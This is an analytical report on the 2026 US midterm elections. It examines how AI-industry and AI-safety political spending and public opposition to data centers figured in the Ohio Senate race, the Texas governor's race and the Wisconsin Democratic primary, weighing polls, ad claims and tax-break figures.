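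The industry's record looked much better earlier in the year. Sludge wrote in April that the industry's groups had won nearly all the races they had spent on. Those were primaries, where few people vote and a well-funded ad campaign may be most of what voters hear about a little-known candidate. In a general election, most voters follow their party, so advertising changes fewer votes.

The perfect record of the industry's critics is less impressive than it looks. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 losses involved only ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from the party. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

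Candidates' party explains the results of the two main networks better than the networks' views on AI do. Gage names 13 notable candidates backed by one of the networks, leaving out the industry's safe seats. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so predicting the results by party alone would have been right 12 times out of 13. Predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right only eight times. The list is incomplete, and some of the Democrats ran in districts that favored their party, but the gap is large.

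Newsweek rated members of Congress on their records and reported the day after the election that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "boosters" of AI. That proportion means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. Newsweek found that Republicans in Congress leaned toward supporting data centers on average, so most of the losers would probably have favored them too.

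### How the groups defended their record

According to Gage, Leading the Future replied that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who actually cared. It has more than $20 million left and donors who can easily give more, so it can afford to wait. The reply does not explain why it lost the contested races it entered, but one election with a strong national swing is a small and unusual sample for judging a strategy.

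A better argument for the network's spending on safe seats is that it wants a law, and members from safe districts vote on laws too. They also tend to stay in Congress longer and rise to lead its committees. Money spent on a sure winner doesn't show what voters think of AI, but it may still make members more willing to listen to the donor when Congress takes up preemption. White regards such spending partly as a way to reward loyalty. That kind of influence is difficult to measure, and a win rate would not capture it even if the group counted its races fairly.

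Fairshake took credit for ending Sherrod Brown's political career in 2024, but he won in 2026 despite $64 million in opposition. Leading the Future borrowed Fairshake's method, so legislators who saw both Brown and Andrews win have less reason to fear that either group can defeat them. In October, before any of these results, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

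Public First claimed a victory. Its leader, Brad Carson, said, "We showed our might," and the network called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But the candidate it had spent the most on, Bores, lost. Public First had also supported Republicans in the hope of building a bloc for AI regulation in both parties, but four of the five Republicans Gage lists for it lost, leaving it with far fewer Republican allies after November than it had sought.

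## The Ohio Senate race: Sherrod Brown against Jon Husted

Sherrod Brown, who won in Ohio despite $64 million in opposition from crypto groups, spent the summer attacking Senator Jon Husted over data centers. Few other Senate candidates focused on the issue as much. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that ads mentioning data centers cost about $5.3 million across all Senate races from January to August, compared with about $32 million in races for governor. If voters punished any senator over data centers, Husted is a likely one, because he had spent six years helping to bring them to Ohio.

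### Husted's record and Brown's

Husted was lieutenant governor from 2019 until January 2025, when Governor Mike DeWine appointed him to the Senate seat that JD Vance had left to become vice president. Sivaraman, in *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*, describes his role in several billion-dollar projects. One month into his term as lieutenant governor, Google announced a $600 million data center in New Albany, near Columbus, with a reported state tax break of $43.5 million over 15 years. Husted later promoted a $7.8 billion investment by Amazon and another $2.3 billion from Google. He argued that data centers created construction jobs and gave rural communities a broader tax base.

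Brown had welcomed the industry too. As a senator he secured $2.8 million in 2010 for research near Dayton on cooling large data centers with water, and in 2015 he praised Amazon for coming to New Albany. He also had a reason to avoid the subject in 2026: construction unions support him, and their members build data centers. Dorsey Hager, who leads the building trades council in central Ohio, estimated that data centers provided at least 40% of its members' working hours.

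Brown's first ad called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accused him of making "sweetheart" tax deals while residents' electricity bills soared. Signal Ohio, a news site, noted that the ad left out what Brown would do. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told the site that Ohio's unions had been unable to deliver many votes, so Brown could risk annoying them. In a later ad, Brown promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity.

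In late July, Husted stopped supporting the tax break he had once championed and conceded that data center companies had "earned that backlash," according to WYSU's *Ohio's US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). He denied that his position had shifted much, saying he had always tried to make the companies pay local property taxes. That defense has little support in New Albany, Ohio's biggest data center cluster, where Signal Ohio (2026) found that all 17 data centers had property tax abatements of between 65% and 100%.

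By the fall both candidates wanted to end the tax break, make companies pay for their own power and let local communities decide on sites. Neither had endorsed a moratorium. For voters who disliked data centers, the candidates therefore differed more in their records than in their policies.

### Did Husted give away $2.5 billion?

In an ad about a large data center under construction in Wood County, in northwest Ohio, Brown told viewers that the developers had come because Husted "gave away $2.5 billion" to billionaires and companies from other states. The figure matches one in a 2025 report for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports the industry. Signal Ohio reported that the Chamber's $2.5 billion covers 2017 to 2024 and combines three kinds of tax break:

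- an exemption from the state's 5.75% sales tax for large data centers
- state tax credits for creating jobs
- local property tax abatements, usually of 75% for 15 to 30 years

The period starts two years before Husted became lieutenant governor, and although he could promote these tax breaks in that office, he could not grant them alone. Local governments granted the property tax abatements. The legislature created the sales tax exemption in 2011, and a state board, the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, approves companies' applications for it, according to Signal Akron's report on the last exemption the board granted before DeWine's pause.

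Officials had also made the most expensive commitments before Husted took office. Amazon, Meta and Google signed agreements between 2014 and 2018, under Governor John Kasich, exempting their equipment from sales tax anywhere in Ohio for up to 40 years, according to *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026). The three companies account for about three-quarters of data center development in the state. Amazon's site in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, received $81 million in state incentives in 2014. Sivaraman puts the tax breaks for past projects that Husted backed at tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction of the sum in the ad.

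As a measure of what the policy cost Ohio, however, $2.5 billion is probably too low.

| Amount | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | State and local tax breaks of all three kinds | 2017–2024 |
| $722 million | State and local sales tax exemptions | 2024 |
| About $2 billion | State and local sales tax exemptions | 2025 |
| $2.3 billion | State sales tax exemptions committed to 18 companies | Up to 40 years |

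The last figure comes from a state spreadsheet that Signal Ohio obtained. Officials wrote in it that the final cost could be "significantly higher." The state's share of the exemption alone came to nearly $1.6 billion in 2025. Adding the 2025 sales tax losses to the Chamber's total gives about $4.5 billion. Husted left state office in January 2025, but much of the loss came from a policy he had supported.

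The money is also tax that Ohio did not collect, not cash it paid out. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation's *Economic Impact of Data Centers in Ohio* (2025) estimates that every dollar of incentives returned about two dollars in state and local revenue. That is a good return if none of the companies would have built in Ohio without the incentives, but if many would have come anyway, the state gave up revenue for nothing. Brown could fairly have accused Husted of championing a policy that cost Ohio billions, but he blamed Husted personally for decisions that governors, legislators and town councils had made.

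A second claim was that tax breaks for data centers had caused electricity bills to rise "by thousands of dollars." The average Ohio bill grew by more than 53% between June 2021 and June 2026. A household whose bill rose steadily from $100 to $153 a month would have paid about $1,600 extra over those five years. The claim is therefore true only for households with larger bills, and only if several years are added together and data centers caused nearly the whole increase.

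### From Gallup's report to the Republican memo

Gallup published its 71% figure eight weeks before Brown's first television ad about data centers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13 | Gallup publishes its article; Ohio legislators announce a committee on data centers |
| May 27 | DeWine pauses new sales tax exemptions |
| June 10 | Republican legislators abandon a bill to shrink the exemption |
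| Week of July 6 | Brown begins his first television ad on data centers |
| July 20 | The Washington Examiner reports two more Brown ads |
| July | Husted introduces the Ratepayer Protection Act |
| August 19 | Axios reveals the Republican committee's memo |
| September 16 | The House passes its version of the act |
| September 17 and 30 | Senate Democrats block it |

*Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* (Cama, 2026) gives the date of the first ad, and *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026) covers the next two.

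Gallup's report probably didn't prompt Brown's attack. The candidates had paid little attention to data centers in 2025, according to Gearino (2026) in *'Pitchfork Populism' Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio's U.S. Senate Race*, but many Ohioans were already angry. Republican legislators voted that summer to abolish the tax exemption for data centers, and DeWine vetoed the change. In late May 2026, the public learned that the exemption had cost 11 times the state's forecast, according to Levy (2026) in *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break*. The news gave Brown a specific grievance about money around the time of his first ad, and in June he called for an end to the tax break.

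Neither campaign appears to have cited Gallup publicly. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, relied on its own private polling in a memo to AI companies. The committee called the race a "dead heat" and described data centers, more than anything else in the contest, as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026) quoted the memo and added Gallup's figure as background.

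The committee warned the companies that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country "will not go near the next one." It also said the companies were responsible for improving data centers' reputation, according to Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026). The committee wanted help from some of the richest companies in the world, so it had a motive to make the danger sound as serious as possible. It was also under pressure over its own spending. In Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, a Republican operative complained that party groups had raised money from technology companies and then withheld it from candidates who needed it.

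The memo is still unusual evidence, because Republicans rarely tell an industry they support that it is hurting their candidate, and the committee gained nothing by making Husted look weak to other donors. But the committee did not publish the polling behind its claim, so outsiders cannot check whether voters named data centers as a reason to oppose him. Husted's campaign rejected the idea that the issue would decide the race, according to WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat* (2026).

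### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Husted introduced his bill one day after one of Brown's July ads came out. The bill would have required state utility commissions to consider rules making data centers pay for the power plants and transmission lines they need. The commissions would have had one year to start and two years to finish, but they could have declined to adopt the rules. The bill would have written parts of Trump's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law without making them compulsory.

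The House passed a similar bill by 417 votes to 3. Its leading sponsors were Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. The next day Husted asked the Senate to approve it without a vote, a request that any one senator can block. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reports that Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected and proposed his own bill, which would have forced the companies to pay. Ohio's other senator, the Republican Bernie Moreno, blocked Heinrich's bill.

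On September 30 the Senate failed to take up the House bill, voting 57 to 43 in favor when it needed 60 votes. Four Democrats joined the Republicans. According to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026), the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless," while the Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election. Both had a point, since the bill would have guaranteed ratepayers nothing and almost every House Democrat who voted had supported it two weeks earlier.

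Newsweek named Husted as the sponsor of the failed bill, but the Senate voted on the version that Evans and Castor had sponsored. Husted and Evans, both Republicans, lost their seats in November despite sponsoring versions of the bill.

### Conditions in Ohio

Ohio had more than 200 data centers by the summer, the fifth most of any state, and developers were planning enormous new ones. OpenAI was behind a 10-gigawatt project on federal land at Piketon in southern Ohio, with a $33.3 billion gas plant to power it. The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026) reports that debate over the site came to dominate the campaign. Google's $500 million project in Lima had also infuriated residents.

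Local opponents of data centers included people who agreed on little else. In August, residents packed a hearing in Millersport, east of Columbus, about a gas plant that would power a data center. They groaned when union leaders from Columbus promised good jobs. Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026) describes an environmentalist, an "election integrity" advocate and an anti-vaccine lobbyist who all expected a lively hearing in nearby Ashville. A volunteer group, Conserve Ohio, tried to put a permanent ban on the largest data centers on the November ballot. The proposal did not qualify in time, and the group began collecting signatures for 2027, but Ohioans in some towns and counties voted on 21 local measures.

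In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. Gallup's figure also happened to be 71%, but Gallup asked about construction in people's own areas. In the spring, polls by Fox News and Emerson College had found smaller majorities of Ohioans opposed to data centers. Both Senate candidates took a milder position than most Ohioans said they wanted, though these polls do not show how much the issue mattered to voters.

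Austin Baurichter, a lawyer who volunteers for Conserve Ohio, criticized both candidates for refusing to back a moratorium, but he thought a reasonable opponent of data centers would vote for the "lesser of two evils." He estimated that about 65% of the group's members were conservative or had voted for Trump in 2024. If many voters like them chose Brown because of Husted's record, data centers could have made a real difference in the race. But his figure is an estimate, not a survey result, and people who join a campaign care far more about its cause than most voters do.

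### Why Brown won

Brown won by about five points, according to Lundry. He had lost to Moreno by just under four in 2024, so the margin moved almost nine points in his favor. Trump carried Ohio by more than 11 points in 2024, according to WYSU's *The US Senate race in Ohio is already drawing more national cash* (2025).

The national swing could account for much of that movement. Democrats gained nine Senate seats, including one in South Carolina, which had voted more Republican than Ohio in 2024. In Ohio, the Democrat Amy Acton won the governorship and a Republican congressman, Mike Carey, lost his seat. Brown had also won by nearly seven points in 2018, another midterm under Trump, when data centers were not an issue. Ohio has become more Republican since then, but a five-point win for Brown is unsurprising in a very good year for Democrats.

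Acton's victory suggests that the same conditions helped both Democrats, but it cannot show how Brown would have done without the data center issue, which may have helped her too. Polling averages had both races about tied in mid-July, as a panel noted in WOSU's *Ad targets Husted on data center support* (2026). Brown had just begun his data center ads and Acton had advertised little, yet both won. Acton's opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, had called the data center boom "a good thing" in 2025 before proposing to halt new projects until their owners were required to give nearby residents free electricity. Acton supported a conditional moratorium of her own.

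The polls provide little evidence that Brown's ads moved many voters. Fox News polls had him ahead by eight points a few weeks before mid-July, apparently before the first ad, and by eight again in August, after a month of attacks on Husted. Sampling error could hide a change of several points. Republicans were also spending heavily against Brown over the same period, so the ads may have kept him from losing ground.

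Brown was also far better known than a typical challenger. He had served three terms in the Senate, and Signal Ohio reported that many voters thought he was still there. Husted encouraged the confusion with an ad that called Brown "Senator" and complained about his 32 years in Washington. Name recognition helped Brown compete in a Republican state, but he was just as well known when he lost in 2024, so it does not explain why he did better this time.

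Democratic ads also linked Husted to a bribery scandal over a 2019 law that bailed out nuclear power plants. Robertson (2026), in *Ohio Democratic Ads Connect Husted to Bribery Scandal*, found that Husted had supported the law and that the energy company in the scandal had backed his campaigns, but that nobody had charged him with wrongdoing. On WOSU's panel in July, the Republican strategist Mike Gonidakis said Husted could not control grocery prices or the war in Iran, and predicted a bad year for Republicans if these problems continued.

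The effect of data centers on the vote is especially hard to separate from that of the cost of living, because Brown blamed data centers for high electricity bills. Voters who were angry mainly about their bills might have chosen Brown even if data centers had not been an issue, since he could have blamed Husted for prices in some other way.

Local results would be a better test than the statewide margin. If Brown improved on his 2024 vote more around Piketon, Lima and the Wood County site than in similar places with no project, that would suggest data centers lost Husted votes there. Even a clear difference would not show that the issue decided the statewide race, since most Ohioans do not live near one of the disputed projects. To change the outcome, the issue would have had to shift the statewide margin by about five points, which would require at least one voter in 40 to switch from Husted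 to Brown.

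## The Texas governor's race: Gina Hinojosa against Greg Abbott

In November 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, celebrated Google's plan to invest $40 billion in the state and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development." Nine months later he told regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the state's main power grid until they had finished an audit. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, a state representative and civil rights lawyer from Austin, wanted a firmer halt, and she defeated him on November 3.

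### Why developers chose Texas and ranchers objected

Texas offers developers cheap land, plenty of energy and few regulations. *‘The most cross-partisan issue I’ve ever seen in my life’* (Levy, 2026) cites a forecast by the property firm JLL that the state will overtake northern Virginia as the world's largest data center market by 2030. A law Abbott signed in 2015 added to the appeal by giving the largest data centers 20-year tax breaks. Hinojosa's campaign site, Gina for Texas, reminded voters of this law on its *Data Centers* page. Hinojosa had a much smaller role, voting in 2017 for a bill that changed the job requirements for the same tax exemption, according to The Daily Signal's *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*.

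By August The Texas Tribune (2026) had identified at least 335 data centers operating in Texas and 248 more planned. Most of the planned sites were in rural, Republican counties, and about half were outside any city. Texas counties have no zoning power, so they can do little to refuse a project. Commissioners in Hood County twice voted down a moratorium in February after a state senator warned that they lacked the authority to impose one. Hill County, south of Fort Worth, passed one 3–2 in May but repealed it a month later when a developer sued for $100 million. People who could not stop a project locally had good reason to complain to the governor.

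Many of them were worried about water. Shortages had already crippled the state's sugar cane industry, and Giles Dalby, a cattle rancher and Republican county commissioner in west Texas, feared that data centers would get water before ranchers in the next drought. In a statewide poll in August, 57% of Texas voters expected more data centers to make the water supply less reliable, and 56% expected them to have a negative effect on local energy bills, according to The Texas Politics Project's *New UT/Texas Politics Project Poll Finds Talarico Leading Paxton, Abbott Leading Hinojosa* (2026).

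### Abbott's orders and Hinojosa's moratorium

Abbott changed position in two steps. On June 10 Abbott (2026) wrote to the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, and to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. The letter directed:

- the commission to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need
- the commission to ensure that connecting data centers lowers residential bills
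- both bodies to report by July 17 on what they could do under existing law
- the commission to start reducing households' transmission costs by July 31

He left the rest to the legislature, which would not meet until January 2027. He promised to work with it to repeal the sales tax exemption, require water-efficient cooling and annual reports on water and electricity use, and protect neighbors from noise. Webb (2026) pointed out in *Push to regulate Texas data centers crimped by calendar* that regulators could approve many new projects before the legislature met.

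Hinojosa campaigned on that delay. In late July she called on Abbott to sign an emergency order halting new data centers until the legislature met. "The thing is, he has the power to do it today," she said in Gina for Texas' *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

In his second order, issued on August 3, Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit all data centers seeking a grid connection before any project moved forward (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Each developer had to disclose its tax breaks, owners, electricity and water use, and measures to protect neighbors. Regulators would refuse to connect any project that did not meet their requirements. Abbott justified the audit partly by citing the poor response to an earlier state survey, which only 28 of 377 companies had answered by June.

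The order paused grid connections, but some news reports made it sound broader. EnergyCapital HTX, a Houston business site, described a freeze on environmental and construction permits, which the order does not mention. A data center with its own power plant could still go ahead, and so could one in El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's grid. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted it was unclear whether the audit covered every project in the queue or only the first group under review. The queue held more than 1,800 projects, most of them data centers, with requests totaling over five times as much power as Texas has ever used at once.

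The order also had no end date. Hinojosa complained that the pause "could be for one day" and predicted on her website that Abbott would lift it right after the election. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle." Nine days after issuing it, Abbott announced that Google and two other companies would comply with his standards, which his office described as "universally implemented" (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

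Hinojosa's moratorium was more a demand on Abbott than a plan for her own term, since a new Texas governor takes office only after the legislature has convened. She promised that as governor she would block a data center's permit if the deal was bad for Texans or residents had had no say. The day after the election, Foxhall (2026) reported in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that Hinojosa still wanted the halt to last until legislators met.

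### What Texans told pollsters

In June and again in August, the University of Texas's Texas Politics Project asked 1,200 registered voters whether they would "support or oppose the construction of a data center in your community." YouGov conducted both polls online. The August poll had a margin of error of 2.8 points, or 3.6 after allowing for weighting. Henson (2026) breaks down the June results in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*.

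| Group | June: support | June: oppose | August: support | August: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 29% | 56% | 30% | 57% |
| Republicans | 42% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
| Independents | 17% | 62% | 19% | 54% |
| Democrats | 15% | 71% | 15% | 75% |
| Suburban voters | 25% | 60% | 26% | 60% |
| Rural voters | 22% | 62% | 25% | 60% |

Opposition in Texas was well below Gallup's 71%, partly because Texans could answer that they had no opinion. Among Texans who took a side in June, 66% were opposed, compared with 72% in Gallup's national survey. The difference among Republicans matters more. Gallup found 63% of them opposed nationally, while Texas Republicans were evenly split, so Abbott risked annoying some of his own voters whichever side he took.

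Opposition in June was lowest among urban Texans, at 45%. But the University of Houston's *Houston-area Residents Embrace AI but Remain Wary of Data Center Expansion*, published in May, found that nearly 63% of Houston-area residents opposed a data center within one mile of their home. Houston may differ from other Texas cities, but asking about a data center so close to home probably also raised opposition.

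Brown (2026), in *Texas Statewide Data Centers Polling Memo*, reports that only 8% of 800 likely voters polled by the Republican firm Cygnal in late July called data centers a top voting issue. Respondents split 46% to 45% on a nearby data center whose developer had made commitments to the community. When Cygnal also mentioned jobs, school revenue and lower bills, 55% were in favor and 34% against. Cygnal found 82% support for "the Abbott plan", but the memo was promoting that plan to Republican candidates, and people readily approve of a list of protections when nobody mentions a cost.

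### Did the Gallup figure change Abbott's mind?

*Data center politics* (McDowell News, 2026) cites Gallup's 71% figure and says it "spurred a noticeable pivot" by elected leaders, with Abbott "chief among them." That is a claim about cause, which is much stronger than saying that Abbott's new position matched public opinion. Comparing the dates of the poll and of Abbott's change in position is a first test of that claim.

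| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Hood County twice votes down a moratorium |
| March | Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick tells state Senate committees to study data centers' water use, energy use and tax exemption |
| By May 1 | State Representative Helen Kerwin asks Abbott for an "immediate pause" in rural communities |
| May 12 | Hill County passes the first county moratorium in Texas |
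| May 13 | Gallup publishes the 71% figure |
| June 5–12 | The University of Texas conducts its first poll on data centers |
| June 10 | Abbott sends his letter to regulators |
| June 23 | The University of Texas publishes its poll |
| Late July | Hinojosa calls for a moratorium |
| July 29–31 | Cygnal conducts its poll |
| August 3 | Abbott orders the audit |

Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, reported Kerwin's request, and The Texas Tribune reported Patrick's instructions.

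Abbott sent his first letter four weeks after Gallup released its finding, so the finding could have influenced him. But Texans had been pressing for restrictions since at least February, and Patrick, a fellow Republican, had acted two months before the release. The University of Texas published its poll 13 days after the June letter, so the poll cannot have prompted that letter. Both the poll and Hinojosa's call for a moratorium could have influenced the August order.

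If Abbott was responding to anger he was already hearing from ranchers and county commissioners, he would have changed position around the time of the Gallup release even without the poll. He also had little need of a national survey that probably included only about 90 Texans, since he began the year with $105 million in campaign funds and could easily pay for polls of his own state.

A memo or an aide's account showing that Abbott's staff discussed the Gallup figure before June 10 would be better evidence that the poll changed his behavior. A cluster of reversals just after May 13 in states where few people had been protesting would also suggest that the poll had an effect, since politicians there would have had less reason to change position without it. The most convincing test would be an experiment in which researchers sent the result to randomly chosen legislators and compared their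 votes with those of the others.

McDowell News offered no evidence of this kind, and people closer to the race gave other reasons for Abbott's reversal. Abbott's letter does not mention a poll. Hinojosa said in Gina for Texas' *Hinojosa on Abbott’s Data Center Reversal* (2026) that he was backtracking because she had been touring the state with her message since the previous year. Cal Jillson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, thought Abbott was sure to win and was protecting weaker Republicans further down the ballot, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. Henson, who helps run the University of Texas poll, was not surprised by the change in an election year, given the strong backlash in rural areas.

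Cygnal's poll is more likely than Gallup's to have influenced Abbott's decision to order a pause. It found that 75% of Texas voters, including 64% of Republicans, wanted to slow down data centers until protections were in place, and Abbott issued the order three days after the last interview. But Cygnal's memo is dated August 4, the day after the order, and has no information on who paid for the poll or whether Abbott's office saw the results early.

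Candidates were clearly aware of polls. Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, told an audience in August, "I've seen the polling," according to *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a New York Times article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He did not say which polling, and he added that leadership meant more than looking at polls. Gallup's figure may have made it easier for politicians like Donalds to explain why they changed position, even if local protests or their own polls had already persuaded them to do so.

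### Why Hinojosa and Tucker won

Hinojosa had 56% of the vote in the election-night count, according to Radcliffe's *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (2026). No Democrat had won the office since Ann Richards in 1990. Radcliffe wrote that Hinojosa had trailed in the polls throughout the campaign, but a September survey of 614 likely voters by ReconMR (2026) had her ahead 49% to 45%. In mid-October, Abbott led 49% to 46% among 2,000 likely voters, according to the University of Houston's *Texas Votes 2026* (2026).

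In the University of Texas polls, Abbott's lead among rural voters grew from 24 points in June to 38 in August, and it was still 34 in ReconMR's September poll. One would expect him to have lost ground in the countryside, where people had protested most, if data centers were costing him votes. Among suburban voters, he went from 5 points ahead in June to 4 points behind in August. Rural and suburban voters were equally opposed to data centers in August, so that opposition alone cannot explain why they moved in different directions. The samples for each type of area are small, so chance could account for much of both shifts. Abbott's new position may also have reassured some rural voters.

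Suzanne Bellsnyder, a former Republican activist who writes a column about rural Texas, had warned in July that people were upset with Abbott. "Whether that translates into voting against him, I don't know," she told Levy. The founders of a Republican-led protest group in Lubbock said they might not vote for Abbott but did not promise to vote for Hinojosa. An Abbott supporter who switches to Hinojosa changes the margin by two votes, twice as much as one who skips the race.

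Cygnal's 8% gives a rough idea of how much the issue could have mattered. Abbott won by almost 11 points in 2022. With 56%, Hinojosa would have won by at least 12 points, a change of about 23. If all of the 8% who called data centers a top issue had switched from Abbott to Hinojosa, the margin would have moved by 16 points, enough to decide the race but not to account for the whole change. Many of those voters were probably Democrats already. If a quarter had switched, the margin would have moved by 4 points, and Hinojosa would have won without those switches. People can also vote partly on an issue they do not rank near the top, so 8% is not a firm upper limit on the share of voters it swayed.

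Broader discontent is more likely the main cause. In the last week of October, *Texas General Election 2026* (2026), a poll of 2,141 likely voters, found that 49% thought the national economy was poor and 54% disapproved of Trump's performance. In August, 54% of Texas voters disapproved of how state leaders were handling prices, while 45% disapproved of how they were handling data centers. Jillson, who in June had expected Abbott to win easily, later told Radcliffe that Abbott had done "nothing in particular wrong, except to be a visible member of Team Red."

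The race for agriculture commissioner was more closely tied to the dispute over water. Clayton Tucker, a rancher, became the first Democrat to win that office since 1986. He told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers had been critical to his victory because ranchers everywhere he went saw them as a threat to their dwindling water supplies.

Tucker knew his audiences well, but people who attend a candidate's events are not typical voters, and winners naturally credit their own message. The University of Houston's October poll gives little support to his explanation for his win. He trailed the Republican Nate Sheets by 46% to 40%, about the same deficit as the Democrats running for attorney general, comptroller and land commissioner. If his message had been winning him extra votes by then, his deficit should have been smaller than theirs. It may have won over ranchers in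 the last three weeks, in which case he should have run ahead of the other Democrats in ranching counties.

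## The Wisconsin governor's race: both parties turn against data centers

In Ohio and Texas, Democrats attacked Republicans who had courted data centers. In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor, Tom Tiffany, made the same attack on a Democrat, David Crowley. Crowley responded by adopting a tougher position than Tiffany's, and he won.

Microsoft was investing more than $7 billion in a data center at Mount Pleasant, in Racine County, where a factory that the electronics company Foxconn had promised in 2017 never materialized as planned. NOTUS's *Data Centers Are Defining the Wisconsin Governor's Race* reports that 55% of voters in an October 2025 Marquette University Law School poll said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. By July 2026 more than three-quarters said so, but only 5% in that month's poll chose data centers as their most important issue.

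### Hong's plan and the Democratic primary

Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who represents a Madison district in the state assembly, called for a moratorium on data centers on January 6. Her plan, which she named CONTROL-ALT-DELETE, would also tie data centers' tax exemptions to continuing economic activity in the state and spend the sales tax they pay on publicly owned clean energy (Hong Campaign, 2026). Hong told Semafor that rural voters had asked her how they could stop data centers.

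Hong's moratorium would have lasted a year. In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Francesca Hong’s Policy on Data Centers Is Unique* (2026), she said it would spare sites already under construction and give the state time to write rules before developers started more. When six Democratic candidates were asked at a June debate to give a one-year moratorium a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, only Hong gave it a thumbs-up.

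Her rivals objected to the pause. Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, argued that it would do nothing about the data centers Wisconsin already had and would take the choice away from towns that wanted new ones. State Senator Kelda Roys thought regulations could pass sooner than a pause. She told Semafor that Hong's moratorium bill had nine cosponsors in the assembly, while a bill to regulate data centers had 49.

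In late July Marquette's poll had Hong at 38%, former lieutenant governor Mandela Barnes at 16%, and Crowley, who had dropped out of the race and returned nine days later, at 7%. But 34% of Democratic primary voters were undecided, and Barnes withdrew soon afterward, so about half the vote was still available.

Crowley won on August 11 with about 39.8% to Hong's 39.4%, a margin of roughly 3,200 votes. Marquette Law School's *David Crowley Wins an Upset with a Familiar Coalition Behind Him* (2026) concludes that the undecided voters apparently voted heavily for him after Barnes left the race and prominent Democrats, including Representative Gwen Moore, endorsed him. Hong's share of the vote was almost exactly the same as her share in the poll.

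The reported reasons for Hong's defeat had little to do with data centers. Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, endorsed Crowley and warned that Hong would probably lose to Tiffany. Crowley told reporters that "people don't like socialists." Hong's old social media posts, including calls to defund the police and to "cancel Thanksgiving", dominated the last week of the race, according to Axios' *Socialist fever breaks* (2026). Republicans apparently also thought she would be easier to beat. According to Axios' *Crowley beats socialist Hong in Wisconsin Democratic governor primary* (2026), Democrats complained that the Republican Governors Association had spent millions on ads that helped her.

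The moratorium probably helped Hong become the front-runner. One supporter told NPR that she backed Hong because nobody else stood up against data centers. But Democrats who disliked data centers could also choose Crowley. Two political action committees supporting him spent about $1.6 million on ads that mentioned data centers, some of which promised that he would "crack down" on them. That was nearly all that campaigns for governor spent on broadcast ads about the subject before the primary. Many voters therefore heard about data centers from Crowley's side and may not have known that he and Hong disagreed about a moratorium.

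### Why unions and business groups preferred limits to a ban

Hong's plan put her at odds with the building trades unions. The electricians' union and the Wisconsin Pipe Trades Association each gave Crowley $86,000, and unions of carpenters, steamfitters and operating engineers made five-figure donations, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Amid Data Center Attack Ads, Crowley Balances Union Support, Public Opinion* (2026).

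A moratorium stops construction work that regulation could direct to more union members. Crowley wanted to require union labor for building data centers. Anne Lofaso, a labor law expert at the University of Cincinnati, told Wisconsin Public Radio that unions gain from working with friendly lawmakers because legislation sets a floor from which they can bargain. Hong also wanted to require union labor, and she assured the unions that she would not interrupt current construction. But her plan would have delayed the new projects that construction workers need when their current ones end.

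Unions outside construction have less to gain. Lofaso noted that many worry that AI will take their members' jobs. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, has members on both sides. It passed a resolution asking for promises that technology companies will pay their energy and water costs, a demand that unions can support whether or not their members build data centers.

Dale Kooyenga, who leads the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce, made the business case against a moratorium. He said that data centers were providing thousands of construction jobs, and that Wisconsin suppliers such as Generac and Modine Manufacturing had hired more people to meet the demand. He wanted each community to judge specific proposals and negotiate its own terms. Because legislators might extend a moratorium, it is harder for companies to plan around than a rule whose cost they can budget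 for.

Kooyenga did not much like the limits either. He complained that every candidate's position was at least partly populism based on inaccurate information, but he considered regulation the less damaging of the two policies on offer. Local control suited developers because they need only one willing town, though willing towns were becoming harder to find. Superior, Wrightstown and two counties had passed their own moratoriums.

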